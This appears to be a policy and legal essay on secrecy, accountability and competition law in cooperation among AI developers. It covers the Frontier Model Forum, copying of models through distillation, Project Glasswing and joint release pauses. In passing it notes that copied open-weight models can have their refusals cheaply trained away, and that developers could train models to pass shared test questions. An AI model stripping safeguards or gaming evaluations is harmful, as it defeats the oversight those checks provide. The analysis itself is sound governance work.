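The political theorist Simone Chambers distinguished two benefits of having to give reasons. The Socratic benefit, as she describes it in *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere*, is that a demand for reasons exposes weak arguments and makes people revise claims they can't defend. The democratic benefit is that speakers who address the public have to offer reasons that people unlike themselves could accept.

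Confidentiality can make discussion more candid, but it can also lead participants to neglect the public interest. In public, speakers are tempted by what Chambers calls plebiscitory reason, shallow appeals designed to please a large audience. An AI executive on a stage might say that the company will never compromise on safety, which commits it to very little. In private, the same executive could admit that a safeguard fails one time in twenty. But private meetings also encourage private reason, which appeals to the interests or values of the people present. Three executives might settle on a three-month delay because it suits their launch calendars, and none of them would be embarrassed to give the others that reason.

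In *On Secrecy*, Tian (2025) proposes remedying the problems of closed meetings by including people with a variety of viewpoints. Safety researchers from three similar companies would probably question one another's test methods well, but they'd be less likely to ask how a delay would affect a hospital that wants to use the model to find security flaws in its own network. Someone who runs hospital security could ask that without the meeting becoming public.

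The philosopher Brian Kogelmann defends closed legislatures partly because donors and lobbyists can't punish politicians whose votes they can't see. This argument doesn't apply to talks among AI developers, because the developers are themselves the interest groups. Even for legislatures, his book *Secret Government* (2021) supports closed deliberation only with outside accountability and a particular way of choosing who takes part.

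### Bad bargains that nobody outside can see

John Pitseys, who advised politicians during the 2010 and 2011 negotiations to form a Belgian government, concedes in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity* that openness can make discussion worse. But he argues that the same faults, including conformity and bargaining, also occur behind closed doors, and that nobody has proved they are milder there. He also argues that the negotiating parties cannot be left to judge whether secrecy improves their decisions, because they benefit from secrecy while a bad agreement harms other people.

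Confidentiality may not be justified even if it improves discussion. Suppose that, among 100 hypothetical agreements between developers, private discussion reduces the number that are bad for the public from 30 to 20. Outsiders can object to a bad agreement and get it changed, but only if they can see at least part of it.

| What the public sees | Bad agreements made | Corrected after objections | Bad agreements left |
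|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the discussion | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The decision and the reasons | 20 | 8 | 12 |

In this example, complete secrecy does worst even though the discussion was better. Closed discussion followed by publication of the decision and the reasons does best. Publication might make participants less frank, but with outsiders correcting 40% of bad agreements, the number of bad ones would have to rise above 33 before complete secrecy did better. Even fully open talks produce fewer than that. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge recommends a similar division for Congress. According to LegBranch's *Is Too Much Transparency Crippling Congressional Deal-Making?* (2016), she thinks the public deserves transparency about the rationale for a deal but not necessarily about the process that led to it.

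The published reasons have to be the real ones, though. Executives who agreed to a delay because it suited their launch calendars could easily claim afterwards that they did it for safety. A confidential record of the discussion that someone outside the companies could read would make this harder.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The agreement of March 2025 passes the easier parts of Thompson's test. The Forum announced the agreement and the three kinds of information it covers (weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities). The members are also public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member.

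That brief, from May 2026, also lists nine permitted uses of shared information, such as detecting threats, testing models, planning for incidents and repairing a company's own systems. The limits matter because the third category can reveal how far a rival has got. But two of the uses are broad, since members may use what they learn for "safety-specific model development" and to inform their internal policies and governance frameworks. B could therefore hear about a dangerous capability in A's model and, within the rules, change its own capability threshold in response. Engineers also can't forget what a rival has told them, so a limit on use depends heavily on good faith.

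The Forum has disclosed much less about results. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for biological and cyber prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The May brief adds that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document gives a count or describes any specific case. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists only three publications about the agreement: the announcement, the update and the brief.

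The text of the agreement is not public, and outsiders don't know how many warnings members have sent, whether some companies receive warnings without sending any, how long repairs take, or what happens to a member that misuses information. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it has named no outside reviewer to verify this. Each member can judge only the warnings it receives. A court or a congressional committee could demand more information, but so far the public has mostly had the Forum's own description of its success.

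The Frontier Model Forum defends confidentiality by arguing that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, liability or competitive harm. It also warns against making participation trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because companies would then share less. These concerns are reasonable for early warnings and near misses, but not for totals. An annual report could give the number of warnings in each category, the typical time to repair and the number of suspected breaches without identifying a company or a technique. American courts already publish a yearly count of the wiretaps that judges authorise, which gives criminals very little useful information.

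The members are therefore justified in keeping most of the agreement's content confidential, but they have only partly met the requirement of second-order publicity. This failing is modest while they use the channel to exchange jailbreaks, but it would become serious if they began using it to decide on thresholds or releases.

### Data on copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but it is adversarial when someone uses it to copy a rival's capabilities in violation of the rival's terms of service.

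The safety argument is strong. A company that runs its own model can filter dangerous requests, but a copy of the model doesn't include those filters. If the copy is released as an open-weight model, anyone can download it and cheaply train away its refusals. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes an estimate by the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by four to six, partly because of distillation. The article's writers are advocates, and they disclose that they helped to shape a bill that would protect such cooperation from competition law.

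The companies also have money at stake. US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). A list of suspicious accounts can help keep hacking abilities away from criminals, but it can also protect sales from a cheaper rival whose model is harmless.

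How much the companies share is unclear. Meserole testified that competition law had led members to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. This testimony is consistent with Bloomberg's report, which concerned detection, but it suggests a more limited effort than the headline did. The Forum's May brief came out five weeks after Bloomberg's report and does not mention distillation. Copying through fake accounts might count as a threat of "unauthorized access", but the Forum has not publicly said whether it includes such copying in that category.

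Companies have good reason to hide the patterns that reveal copiers, since copiers would change their behaviour if they knew what those patterns were. According to Just Security, the useful data includes account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, which let companies match identical prompts without reading them. But none of this justifies hiding the definition of adversarial distillation. If the definition is loose, a university researcher or a small American competitor might lose access to three leading models at once, without knowing that the companies had shared information.

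Customers should be told what counts as a violation, what data about them companies pass to rivals, how long rivals keep it, and how to appeal. The companies could publish how many accounts they closed after a shared warning, and how many of those cases involved a dangerous capability. The safety argument would look much stronger if nearly all did. If most involved ordinary writing or customer service, the arrangement would look more like joint protection of revenue, which may be legitimate but needs a different defence.

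### An illustrative disclosure schedule

In an imaginary meeting in March, safety staff from companies A, B and C discuss risks in their models. A describes a jailbreak that works on all three companies' models and reports that its unreleased model has failed a hacking test. The three agree on a minimum hacking test that each will run before any release. When someone from B starts to mention B's launch date, a lawyer stops the conversation. The schedule only illustrates how the grounds for confidentiality could work together, and it assumes a regulator whose staff can read confidential records.

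| Item | Who learns it, and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for sharing and using information | The public, before the meeting | Attackers gain nothing from them |
| Date, companies and agenda headings | The public, within two days | Outsiders need to know that there is something to ask about |
| Names of staff | The regulator at once; the public sees job titles | Hackers could target people who know the jailbreak |
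| The agreed test standard, the reasons and the rejected alternatives | The public, at once | Outsiders bear the risk if the standard is too low |
| The exact test questions | The regulator only | Developers could train models to pass them |
| General description of the jailbreak | The public, after repair or 90 days, whichever comes first | Developers need time to fix it |
| Working text of the jailbreak | The affected developers and the regulator; never the public | It remains useful to attackers |
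| A's failed test | The regulator at once; the public on release, or after six months if A withholds the model | A has a temporary commercial interest |
| Who argued for what | The regulator gets full minutes; the public gets the arguments without names after a year | Staff may speak less frankly if quoted |
| B's remark about its launch date | The regulator, the next day; the public sees it in a yearly count of breaches | It could help the companies coordinate releases |
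| Personal data about users who tried the jailbreak | Never the public | The users have a right to privacy |

Six months may be too long to hide a failed test if A already uses the model internally, and 90 days may be too short for a jailbreak that nobody can fix. The companies should be able to ask for an extension, but someone outside them should decide whether to grant it.

The schedule also covers only what people write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that officials who expect requests for their documents may switch from writing to talking, and A, B and C could likewise settle the difficult questions over dinner. As a partial remedy, each company could require its staff to log every contact with a rival about testing or releases, including dinners, and give the log to the regulator. The regulator could then compare the three logs and ask why a dinner that all three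 companies attended appears in only two of them.

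## How competition law judges a safety agreement

The lawyer who cut off B's remark about its launch date was worried about competition law. The same law applies to the rest of the meeting, because A, B and C agreed that none of them would release a model without first running the same hacking test. The subscribers in *Buist* still have to prove that an agreement exists, but here a court could go straight to whether the agreement is legal. The companies would want to argue that it makes people safer. American courts give that argument very little weight. European authorities give it more, but mostly when the people it protects are also the companies' customers.

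### From agreement to violation in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids "every" contract in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would ban nearly all contracts, because a mill that promises its flour to one bakery can no longer sell that flour to another. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints, and they begin by classifying the restraint.

Lawyers call an agreement between competitors a naked restraint if it does nothing except fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Under the per se rule, courts condemn such an agreement without asking whether it did any harm, even if the price was fair.

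A restraint is ancillary if it helps a legitimate deal to work. In the English case of *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The public lost a possible competitor, but nobody would pay much for a bakery if the old owner could open another next door. Courts judge ancillary restraints, and most other agreements, under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court set out the usual three steps in a 2018 case about American Express:

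1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example through higher prices, lower output or worse products.
2. The defendants show that it also benefits competition.
3. The plaintiff shows that the defendants could have achieved the benefit with less harm to competition.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also mentions an intermediate "quick look" review for agreements whose harm is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. In these cases, the court skips most of the first step and asks the defendants to justify the agreement.

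A safety agreement is most likely to fail at the second step of the rule of reason, because defendants can only offer reasons that concern competition, however sensible their other reasons are.

### Engineers who would not bid

The leading case on safety as a reason to restrict competition is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who designed bridges, factories and other structures. Its code of ethics forbade them to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer. The client chose by reputation and then negotiated the fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could try another engineer but could not compare offers. An engineer whose client insisted on bids had to withdraw.

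The government sued in 1972. The Society answered that bidding would tempt engineers to quote too little and then save money on the design, which could endanger the public. An engineer might prefer to do careful work, but would lose the job to a competitor who took less care and charged less. AI developers who fear a race to the bottom make the same kind of argument.

The trial judge made no finding on whether bidding had ever led to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court agreed that none was necessary, because the Society had no defence even if it was right about the danger. In passing the Sherman Act, Congress had decided that competition improves safety and quality as well as price, and judges could not reopen that decision industry by industry. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".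 In the Court's view, an industry that considered itself special should ask Congress for an exemption.

The Court left clients free to choose a safer design over a cheaper one, and engineers free to decide independently not to quote a price before they understood the job. The Society's mistake was to make the choice between safety and price for every client.

### Lawyers who stopped work

Twelve years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) involved a group with a more sympathetic cause. Private lawyers in Washington who defended poor people accused of crimes earned at most $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In August 1983 the mayor told them he sympathised but had no money. About 100 lawyers then agreed to take no new cases until their pay rose, and on 6 September about 90% of those who regularly did this work stopped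 accepting new cases. Within ten days, the officials who ran the criminal courts thought the system was close to collapse. The city raised the rate to $35, and the lawyers went back to work.

The Federal Trade Commission brought a case, but its administrative judge wanted to dismiss it because city officials seemed to think the outcome was good for everyone. The Commission disagreed and applied the per se rule, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision. The Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low and that defendants now had better lawyers, but neither point mattered because competitors had withheld their services to raise the price.

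The Court compared the per se rule to a speed limit. A skilled driver may be safe at high speed, but the police can fine that driver without proving any danger, because every speeder poses some risk. Justice Brennan, dissenting in part, found the comparison unconvincing for a boycott that was also a political protest. He wanted the Commission to prove first that the lawyers had market power.

The lawyers also said they had only been trying to get a law passed. Competitors may lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals, but the Court distinguished a restraint that a law creates from a restraint that companies impose to obtain the law. AI developers may likewise ask Congress together for a mandatory pause, but if they jointly stopped releasing models to pressure Congress into passing one, they would meet the same objection.

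### What the two cases rule out

Felstead expects American courts to reject the claim that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry, but does not conclude that American law has no place for safety. The opinion about the engineers supports this narrower reading. The Court wrote that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" competition and that deception is a proper subject for them. It also let the Society ask the trial court to approve a more limited rule against deceptively low bids.

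A footnote in the same opinion allows some safety restrictions on how companies market a product, if the restrictions don't harm competition and are ancillary to protecting the public. Its example is *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), in which a maker of hair products had stopped a wholesaler from selling the maker's professional line to amateurs, who might injure themselves.

Developers can therefore defend a safety agreement in court by arguing that it doesn't restrict competition, or that it improves competition, for example by showing buyers which model is safer. But they can't concede that it restricts competition and then argue that less competition is safer.

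Later courts have mostly followed this approach. In 1993 a federal appeals court allowed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to defend an agreement among universities on financial aid, partly because the agreement might have given poorer students more choice. The university could describe this social benefit as a benefit to customers too. In 2021 the Supreme Court relied on both of the earlier cases when it refused to give the association that runs American college sports special treatment for its social aims.

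Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The Supreme Court trusts competition to improve safety because buyers can choose between offers, but a hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never have bought a model from anyone. This is a good objection to the Court's economics, but it does less to distinguish AI from engineering, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the possible harm is new, and no court has decided whether that justifies more lenient treatment.

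### Article 101 and benefits to people who are not customers

*The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* (Czapracka, Harjula and colleagues, 2023) explains that Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits agreements between competitors that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A restriction "by object" is similar to a per se violation because the authority doesn't have to prove any effects. In a 2008 case, Irish beef processors had agreed to pay some processors to close because the industry had too much capacity. The European Court of Justice treated the agreement as a restriction by object, even though the processors were trying to rescue the industry. It would probably treat a joint pause by AI developers the same way.

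The difference from American law comes next. Under Article 101(3), companies can defend any restriction, including one by object, if they prove that it meets four conditions. UK law has the same ones, which the law firm Slaughter and May's *CMA publishes its sustainability guidance* summarises:

1. The agreement contributes to objective benefits, such as better production or technical progress.
2. The restriction is indispensable to those benefits.
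3. Consumers receive a fair share of them.
4. The agreement does not substantially eliminate competition.

Under the second condition, the companies have to show that they could not have achieved the benefit separately. The race to the bottom is a useful argument here, because any company acting alone would lose its customers to the others. In an American court, the same argument would sound like the engineers' claim that competition is unsafe.

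The third condition is harder, because a pause may benefit people other than those it disadvantages. Competition authorities have considered this problem mostly in relation to the environment. If detergent makers agree to stop selling a cheap polluting product, their customers pay more and people who live near rivers benefit.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) have a chapter on sustainability agreements. According to the economist Rosenboom (2024), the Commission counts benefits to society only where the people who benefit are substantially the same as the customers in the affected market. Rosenboom suggests the Commission may be cautious because a more generous rule might spread to other markets, and because customers might object to paying higher prices for everyone else's benefit. A commentary published by PYMNTS complains that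 the guidelines don't make clear how much weight such benefits carry and seem to put a heavy burden of proof on the companies.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) starts from a similar rule. According to the law firm Travers Smith, the buyers of the product must normally receive fair compensation, and a benefit to the country or the planet is not enough. But the CMA's *Green agreements guidance* makes an exception for agreements that help combat climate change, where benefits to all UK consumers may count. *Green agreements*, by the consultancy Oxera, traces the exception to what the CMA calls the "exceptional nature" of the harms from climate change.

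Suppose 10 million people in the UK subscribe to A's and B's models, and a joint pause costs each of them £30 in delayed improvements. Suppose the pause also prevents cyberattacks that would have cost each of the country's roughly 70 million residents £15.

| Whose benefits count | Benefit | Cost to subscribers | Do the benefits outweigh the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers only | £150 million | £300 million | No |
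| Everyone in the UK | £1,050 million | £300 million | Yes |

The pause would fail under the ordinary rule but could pass under the climate rule. Neither the EU nor the UK offers A and B an equivalent rule for AI safety. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* notes that the EU guidelines cover the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals in general, while the UK guidance covers only the environment. An agreement to protect hospitals and power grids might fit one of the UN goals, but the EU would count mainly the benefits to customers. The UK counts everyone's benefits, but only for climate agreements.

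The CMA could decide that an AI catastrophe is exceptional too. During the consultation, Cleary Gottlieb wanted the guidance to go further and let companies count benefits worldwide. The case against this is that legislators, not competition authorities, should deal with harm to society, because otherwise any cartel could claim large and distant benefits that nobody can measure.

European law also has a defence outside Article 101(3). In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted the Dutch bar association's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the association could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. The American engineers lost with a rather similar defence. In December 2023 the Court limited the *Wouters* defence to agreements that don't restrict competition by object, so it would help developers who agree on a common test more than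 developers who agree to pause.

### Shared threat data and common tests

If developer A sends developer B a jailbreak and a way to block it, neither company sells less, and B's customers get a better product. An American court would apply the rule of reason, which first requires the plaintiff to show harm to competition, and the plaintiff would struggle to do so. A 2015 statute also exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law, although Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers it uncertain how much AI safety research the exemption covers. The antitrust risk comes from other information in the message, such as A's launch date.

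A common test carries somewhat more risk, depending on what the companies promise to do with the results.

| What A, B and C agree | Likely American analysis |
|---|---|
| Each runs the same test and publishes its score | Rule of reason; easy to defend, because buyers can compare models |
| None releases a model that scores below a pass mark | Probably rule of reason, but harder, because the mark keeps some products off the market |
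| None tests more strictly than the standard, or advertises that it does | Close to a naked restraint, because the companies stop competing on safety |

The agreement from the imaginary March meeting belongs near the first row. It requires a test before release but doesn't say what happens to a model that fails. A pass mark would make the agreement more useful and also more like a limit on output. The companies could argue that buyers can't inspect a model themselves, so a minimum standard gives buyers confidence in the whole market. Courts have accepted that kind of reasoning for some professional rules because it treats the standard as a way to make competition work better.

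The third row shows that competition law can protect safety. The European Commission has fined carmakers for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes beyond the legal minimum. An AI safety standard that companies also agreed not to exceed would deserve the same suspicion, however high they set it.

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic held back its model Mythos in the first half of 2026, it gave selected companies access through a consortium called Project Glasswing. Singh reports in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the model had found thousands of security flaws in a single day, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 40 companies joined the consortium, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike. Members could use the model only to find and repair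 flaws in the systems behind critical infrastructure, and were to share information and best practices.

Singh argues that the project could violate section 1 in two ways. The partners might align their behaviour by exchanging information privately, and leaving everyone else out might amount to a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. Google could repair its browser before rival browser makers could do the same, and CrowdStrike gained an advantage over smaller security firms. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also missing from the consortium, and the criteria for joining were unclear. Singh adds that AI companies have exaggerated dangers before. OpenAI at first withheld its early model GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it had warned of did not occur after it released the model.

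A serious weakness in the boycott argument is that Mythos belonged to Anthropic. Since the *Colgate* case of 1919, American law has generally let a company choose its own customers, and the hair products case shows that a company can have a safety reason for limiting who they are. A boycott under section 1 requires more, such as an agreement between Anthropic and Google to keep a rival browser maker out. Singh calls the project "clearly" a concerted action but offers no evidence that the partners had any say over who else could join. If they had no say, the 40 companies were just customers who accepted Anthropic's terms.

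Even a real agreement to exclude others would not automatically be illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court reserved the per se rule for groups that have market power or control something rivals need in order to compete. Singh could reply that a model able to find thousands of hidden flaws is something that security firms, at least, need in order to compete. This reply would be stronger if access had stayed exclusive for years. A head start of a few months matters less, though it can still be valuable when attackers are about to get similar tools.

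The benefits also depend on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. The project restricted supply if Anthropic would have released the model publicly, but if it would have released the model to nobody, the project gave more than 40 companies access they would not have had. Some of the benefit also went to outsiders, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who uses it, including the repairer's rivals.

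Singh is more persuasive about the exchange of information. Google and Microsoft develop AI models as well as software, so a channel for reporting security flaws could also carry information about what Mythos could do and when Anthropic planned to sell it. Singh wants Anthropic to submit the arrangement to the Justice Department for a formal opinion, which could limit the information exchanged, the length of the exclusivity and the uses of the model. During the pandemic, the department quickly gave such opinions to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate. Anthropic could also have answered much of the criticism itself by publishing its criteria for choosing partners and a date for wider access.

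### A joint pause

A pause carries the most legal risk because the agreement itself keeps products off the market. Its legality depends largely on whether each company can still decide for itself. Using an outside tester reduces this risk less than one might expect. The table compares five designs, and its American column draws on Felstead's analysis of coordinated pausing.

| Design | United States | European Union |
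|---|---|---|
| Each company tests its own models and decides alone | No agreement, so no violation | Lawful, unless contact between them reduced uncertainty |
| Each hires an outside tester, sees only its own results and decides alone | Little risk | Little risk |
| The companies promise one another to pause, and test their own models | High risk of per se condemnation | Probably a restriction by object; must satisfy Article 101(3) |
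| The companies promise to pause when a shared tester finds a danger in anyone's model | Still risky, but with a better argument for the rule of reason | Probably still a restriction by object, but easier to justify |
| A statute requires the pause | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy | No violation if the law leaves the companies no choice |

The second design is close to the first step of Amodei's plan, in which evaluators work inside each company. Holland & Knight notes that this step needs no coordination between competitors. The evaluators could work for several developers, as long as they didn't pass one developer's test results or release dates to another. If they did, a court might see them as the hub through which the developers reached an understanding.

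In the fourth design, each company signs a separate contract with the tester, but A's failed test still stops B's work. Felstead thinks an independent tester and objective criteria would help the companies argue that a court should apply the rule of reason. These safeguards make it harder for A and B to call a pause whenever sales are slow. But if each company signs only because the others are signing too, the separate contracts still amount to a common promise.

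#### Per se rule or rule of reason

Output limits are a standard example of a per se violation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits without further inquiry. The Court applied the rule of reason to football because teams can't produce a contest without agreeing on rules, but it still struck down the limits. AI developers can't easily use this exception, since each can produce a model without the others' help. They could argue instead that judges have too little experience with safety pauses to condemn them without further inquiry.

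They could also point to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion about the trial lawyers. The Court stressed that the lawyers had fixed prices as well as boycotted the city, and noted that the more defensible boycotts Justice Brennan cited had nothing to do with price. A pause that started after a failed test and involved no agreement on prices would be different. However, the Court also quoted with approval the view that restricting supply is the essence of price fixing, and a pause restricts supply, so it is uncertain which rule a court would apply.

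The pause might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. Suppose A and B, which together have most of the market, agree to hold back their new models for three months after one of the models fails a hacking test. At the first step, a plaintiff can show that customers have to wait. At the second, A and B have to name a benefit to competition, and they might say that customers get a more thoroughly tested product. The plaintiff will reply that A could have offered such a product on its own, and that customers who wanted it could have bought it.

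A and B will then want to argue that neither could have waited alone without losing customers to the other. That may be true, but the engineers made the same argument, and the Supreme Court refused to consider it. Stronger proof of a race to the bottom would only bring A and B closer to that defence. They would do better with evidence that the pause made competition possible, for example because no hospital would buy any model until the industry had fixed a flaw that all the models shared.

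The engineers' ban was permanent and covered simple and complicated projects alike. A pause could be narrower, covering only models with the dangerous ability, starting only after a failed test and ending on a fixed date. Those limits would give the plaintiff less to attack at the third step, but they would not make safety count as a benefit to competition.

#### The same pause in Europe

European judges would ask A and B for different evidence. To meet the first condition of Article 101(3), the companies would need test results showing a real danger that three months of work could reduce. For the second, they would have to explain why they couldn't wait separately and why two months would not have been enough. The third would be the hardest to meet, for the reasons the £30 example illustrates. The companies would have a better chance if the danger fell mainly on their own customers.

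The fourth condition is easier to meet if the companies keep competing on price and on their existing models. A pause that included every leading developer would still end competition in new models while it lasted. For environmental agreements, Travers Smith reads the UK guidance as allowing even the elimination of all competition "for a limited time" if it leads to a more sustainable and competitive market later. This reading is encouraging for short pauses, but nobody has applied it to AI.

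#### What independent decisions give up

The designs with the least legal risk also give developers the least assurance. This may not matter much in an assurance game, where each company prefers to delay a release if the others do, because outside testers could publish whether each company was following its own policy, and each could decide to delay after seeing that the others had. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by releasing even if the others delay, the companies also need penalties, and imposing them by statute is legally much safer than by private contract.

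### Competition law as accountability

A competition court can make AI developers' executives testify under oath and hand over their messages, and few other forums can question developers as thoroughly. As Felstead explains, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil cases, so developers can't avoid the law by winning over one administration. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. A company convicted under section 1 can be fined $100 million or more, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years.

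Damages can be large even when each customer loses little. If a three-month pause made a subscription worth $2 less each month to 20 million people, they would lose $120 million. The court would triple this to $360 million, and each company could owe the whole amount if the others didn't pay. Judges can also block the agreement, though each company would remain free to delay its own model.

The public may learn less from a lawsuit than the judge does. Courts often let companies keep commercial documents confidential during a case, and many cases settle before trial. A settlement could compensate the subscribers without revealing to anyone outside the case what the developers said to one another.

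A more basic problem is that the court measures harm to competition. Subscribers can sue over a pause that is too long, but a hospital that suffers an attack can't recover under section 1 merely because the pause was too short. People who think developers are too careful can therefore bring their complaint under competition law, but people who think developers are too careless usually can't. The exception is an agreement that stops developers from competing on safety, as in the third row of the table on common tests.

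Competition law may also deter cooperation that a court would have allowed. The CMA's *Environmental sustainability and the UK competition and consumer regimes* warned that legal uncertainty could have a "chilling effect" on green agreements. The evidence that this happens in AI is suggestive but thin. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may be the reason, though the companies could also have been protecting trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's director has described similar caution among its members, but companies that want an exemption have reason to emphasise such fears.

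Official encouragement doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In the trial lawyers' case, the Federal Trade Commission held that the city's approval would not have excused the boycott, even though the city was the customer. Developers who agreed to a pause because the White House favored it could still be sued by a state attorney general or a group of subscribers.

Some of this deterrence is useful. In the March meeting, fear of a lawsuit led the lawyer to stop B from mentioning its launch date, which had no bearing on safety. But the same fear might have led a lawyer to stop A from describing its failed hacking test, which B and C needed to know about to check their own models.

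## Antitrust exemptions and guidance, and what could be asked in return

A lawyer who might stop A from describing its failed hacking test would worry less if someone with authority had said beforehand that such conversations were legal. Much of the American argument about AI and competition law in 2026 was over who should give that assurance and in what form. A law-firm article on Mondaq warns against treating exemptions, safe harbours and guidance as interchangeable, because they give different degrees of protection, although people often call any such assurance a waiver. The three also differ in how much the public learns about what the companies are doing.

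### Five kinds of relief

| Relief | Who grants it | Whom it binds | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Courts, federal agencies and private plaintiffs, and the states as far as the statute covers their laws | The statute, but the companies' conduct only if the statute requires it |
| Reduced damages | Congress, for ventures that notify the government | Courts and plaintiffs, but only on how much plaintiffs recover | The members' names and the venture's general aims |
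| Safe harbour in guidelines | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No court or private plaintiff, though the agencies normally follow their own guidelines | The guidelines, but not who relies on them |
| Letter on a specific plan | The Justice Department or the FTC | Nobody outside the agency, which can change its mind | The request and the answer, without trade secrets |
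| Enforcement discretion | The officials who decide which cases to bring | Nobody | Usually nothing |

Only Congress can protect companies from private plaintiffs such as the subscribers in *Buist*. A judge may find an agency's guidance persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. In the earlier example of a pause that cost subscribers $120 million, the companies would owe nothing under an exemption, $120 million if damages were limited to the actual loss, and the tripled sum of $360 million if they had only a favorable letter from the Justice Department.

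Enforcement discretion is the easiest relief to get and the worst for accountability. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was asked about the reported cooperation between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against model copying. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he would not discuss the case and said only that the division monitors such things. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the division had examined the arrangement and found nothing wrong or had not examined it at all, and the companies couldn't rely on his answer.

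### Routes that already exist

#### Joint research ventures

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, helps competitors that do research together by requiring courts to judge their venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual losses. The government then publishes who the members are and roughly what they plan to do.

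The Act would suit A and B well if they set up a joint laboratory to design hacking tests. It wouldn't suit a joint pause, because it excludes most agreements that stop members from doing other research of their own. It is also little use to an engineer who finds a jailbreak and wants to call a competitor right away, because the notification process generally depends on a formal contract, as Just Security points out.

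#### Guidelines and letters

Until December 2024, the DOJ and FTC had guidelines, issued in 2000, on collaboration between competitors. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* describes their main safe harbour, under which the agencies would not challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Three of the largest AI developers would almost certainly exceed that limit. A separate safe harbour for research was more promising, because it applied whenever at least three other independent research efforts could compete with the joint one. Neither safe harbour covered agreements that courts condemn under the per se rule, which may include a joint pause.

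Companies can also describe a specific plan in writing to the Antitrust Division, which replies with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue. The request and the letter both become public, apart from confidential business information, so outsiders learn more from this process than from any other kind of agency relief. The division considers only proposed conduct, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could ask about the standards body they hope to launch in 2027, but they couldn't get a letter about the talks they have already held.

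Just Security objects that letters often take months. That is fair criticism of the usual practice, but in 2020 the agencies promised answers within seven days to companies working on the pandemic, so the delay partly reflects priorities. Seven days would still be too long to wait when a single jailbreak is urgent, but it would be quick enough for a letter covering a standing arrangement to exchange jailbreaks, which the companies could then use whenever they found one.

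#### The cybersecurity precedent

Security companies made much the same argument a decade earlier. In 2014 the agencies found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a roadblock to legitimate sharing. The statement covered technical information such as malware signatures, which reveals little about prices or output.

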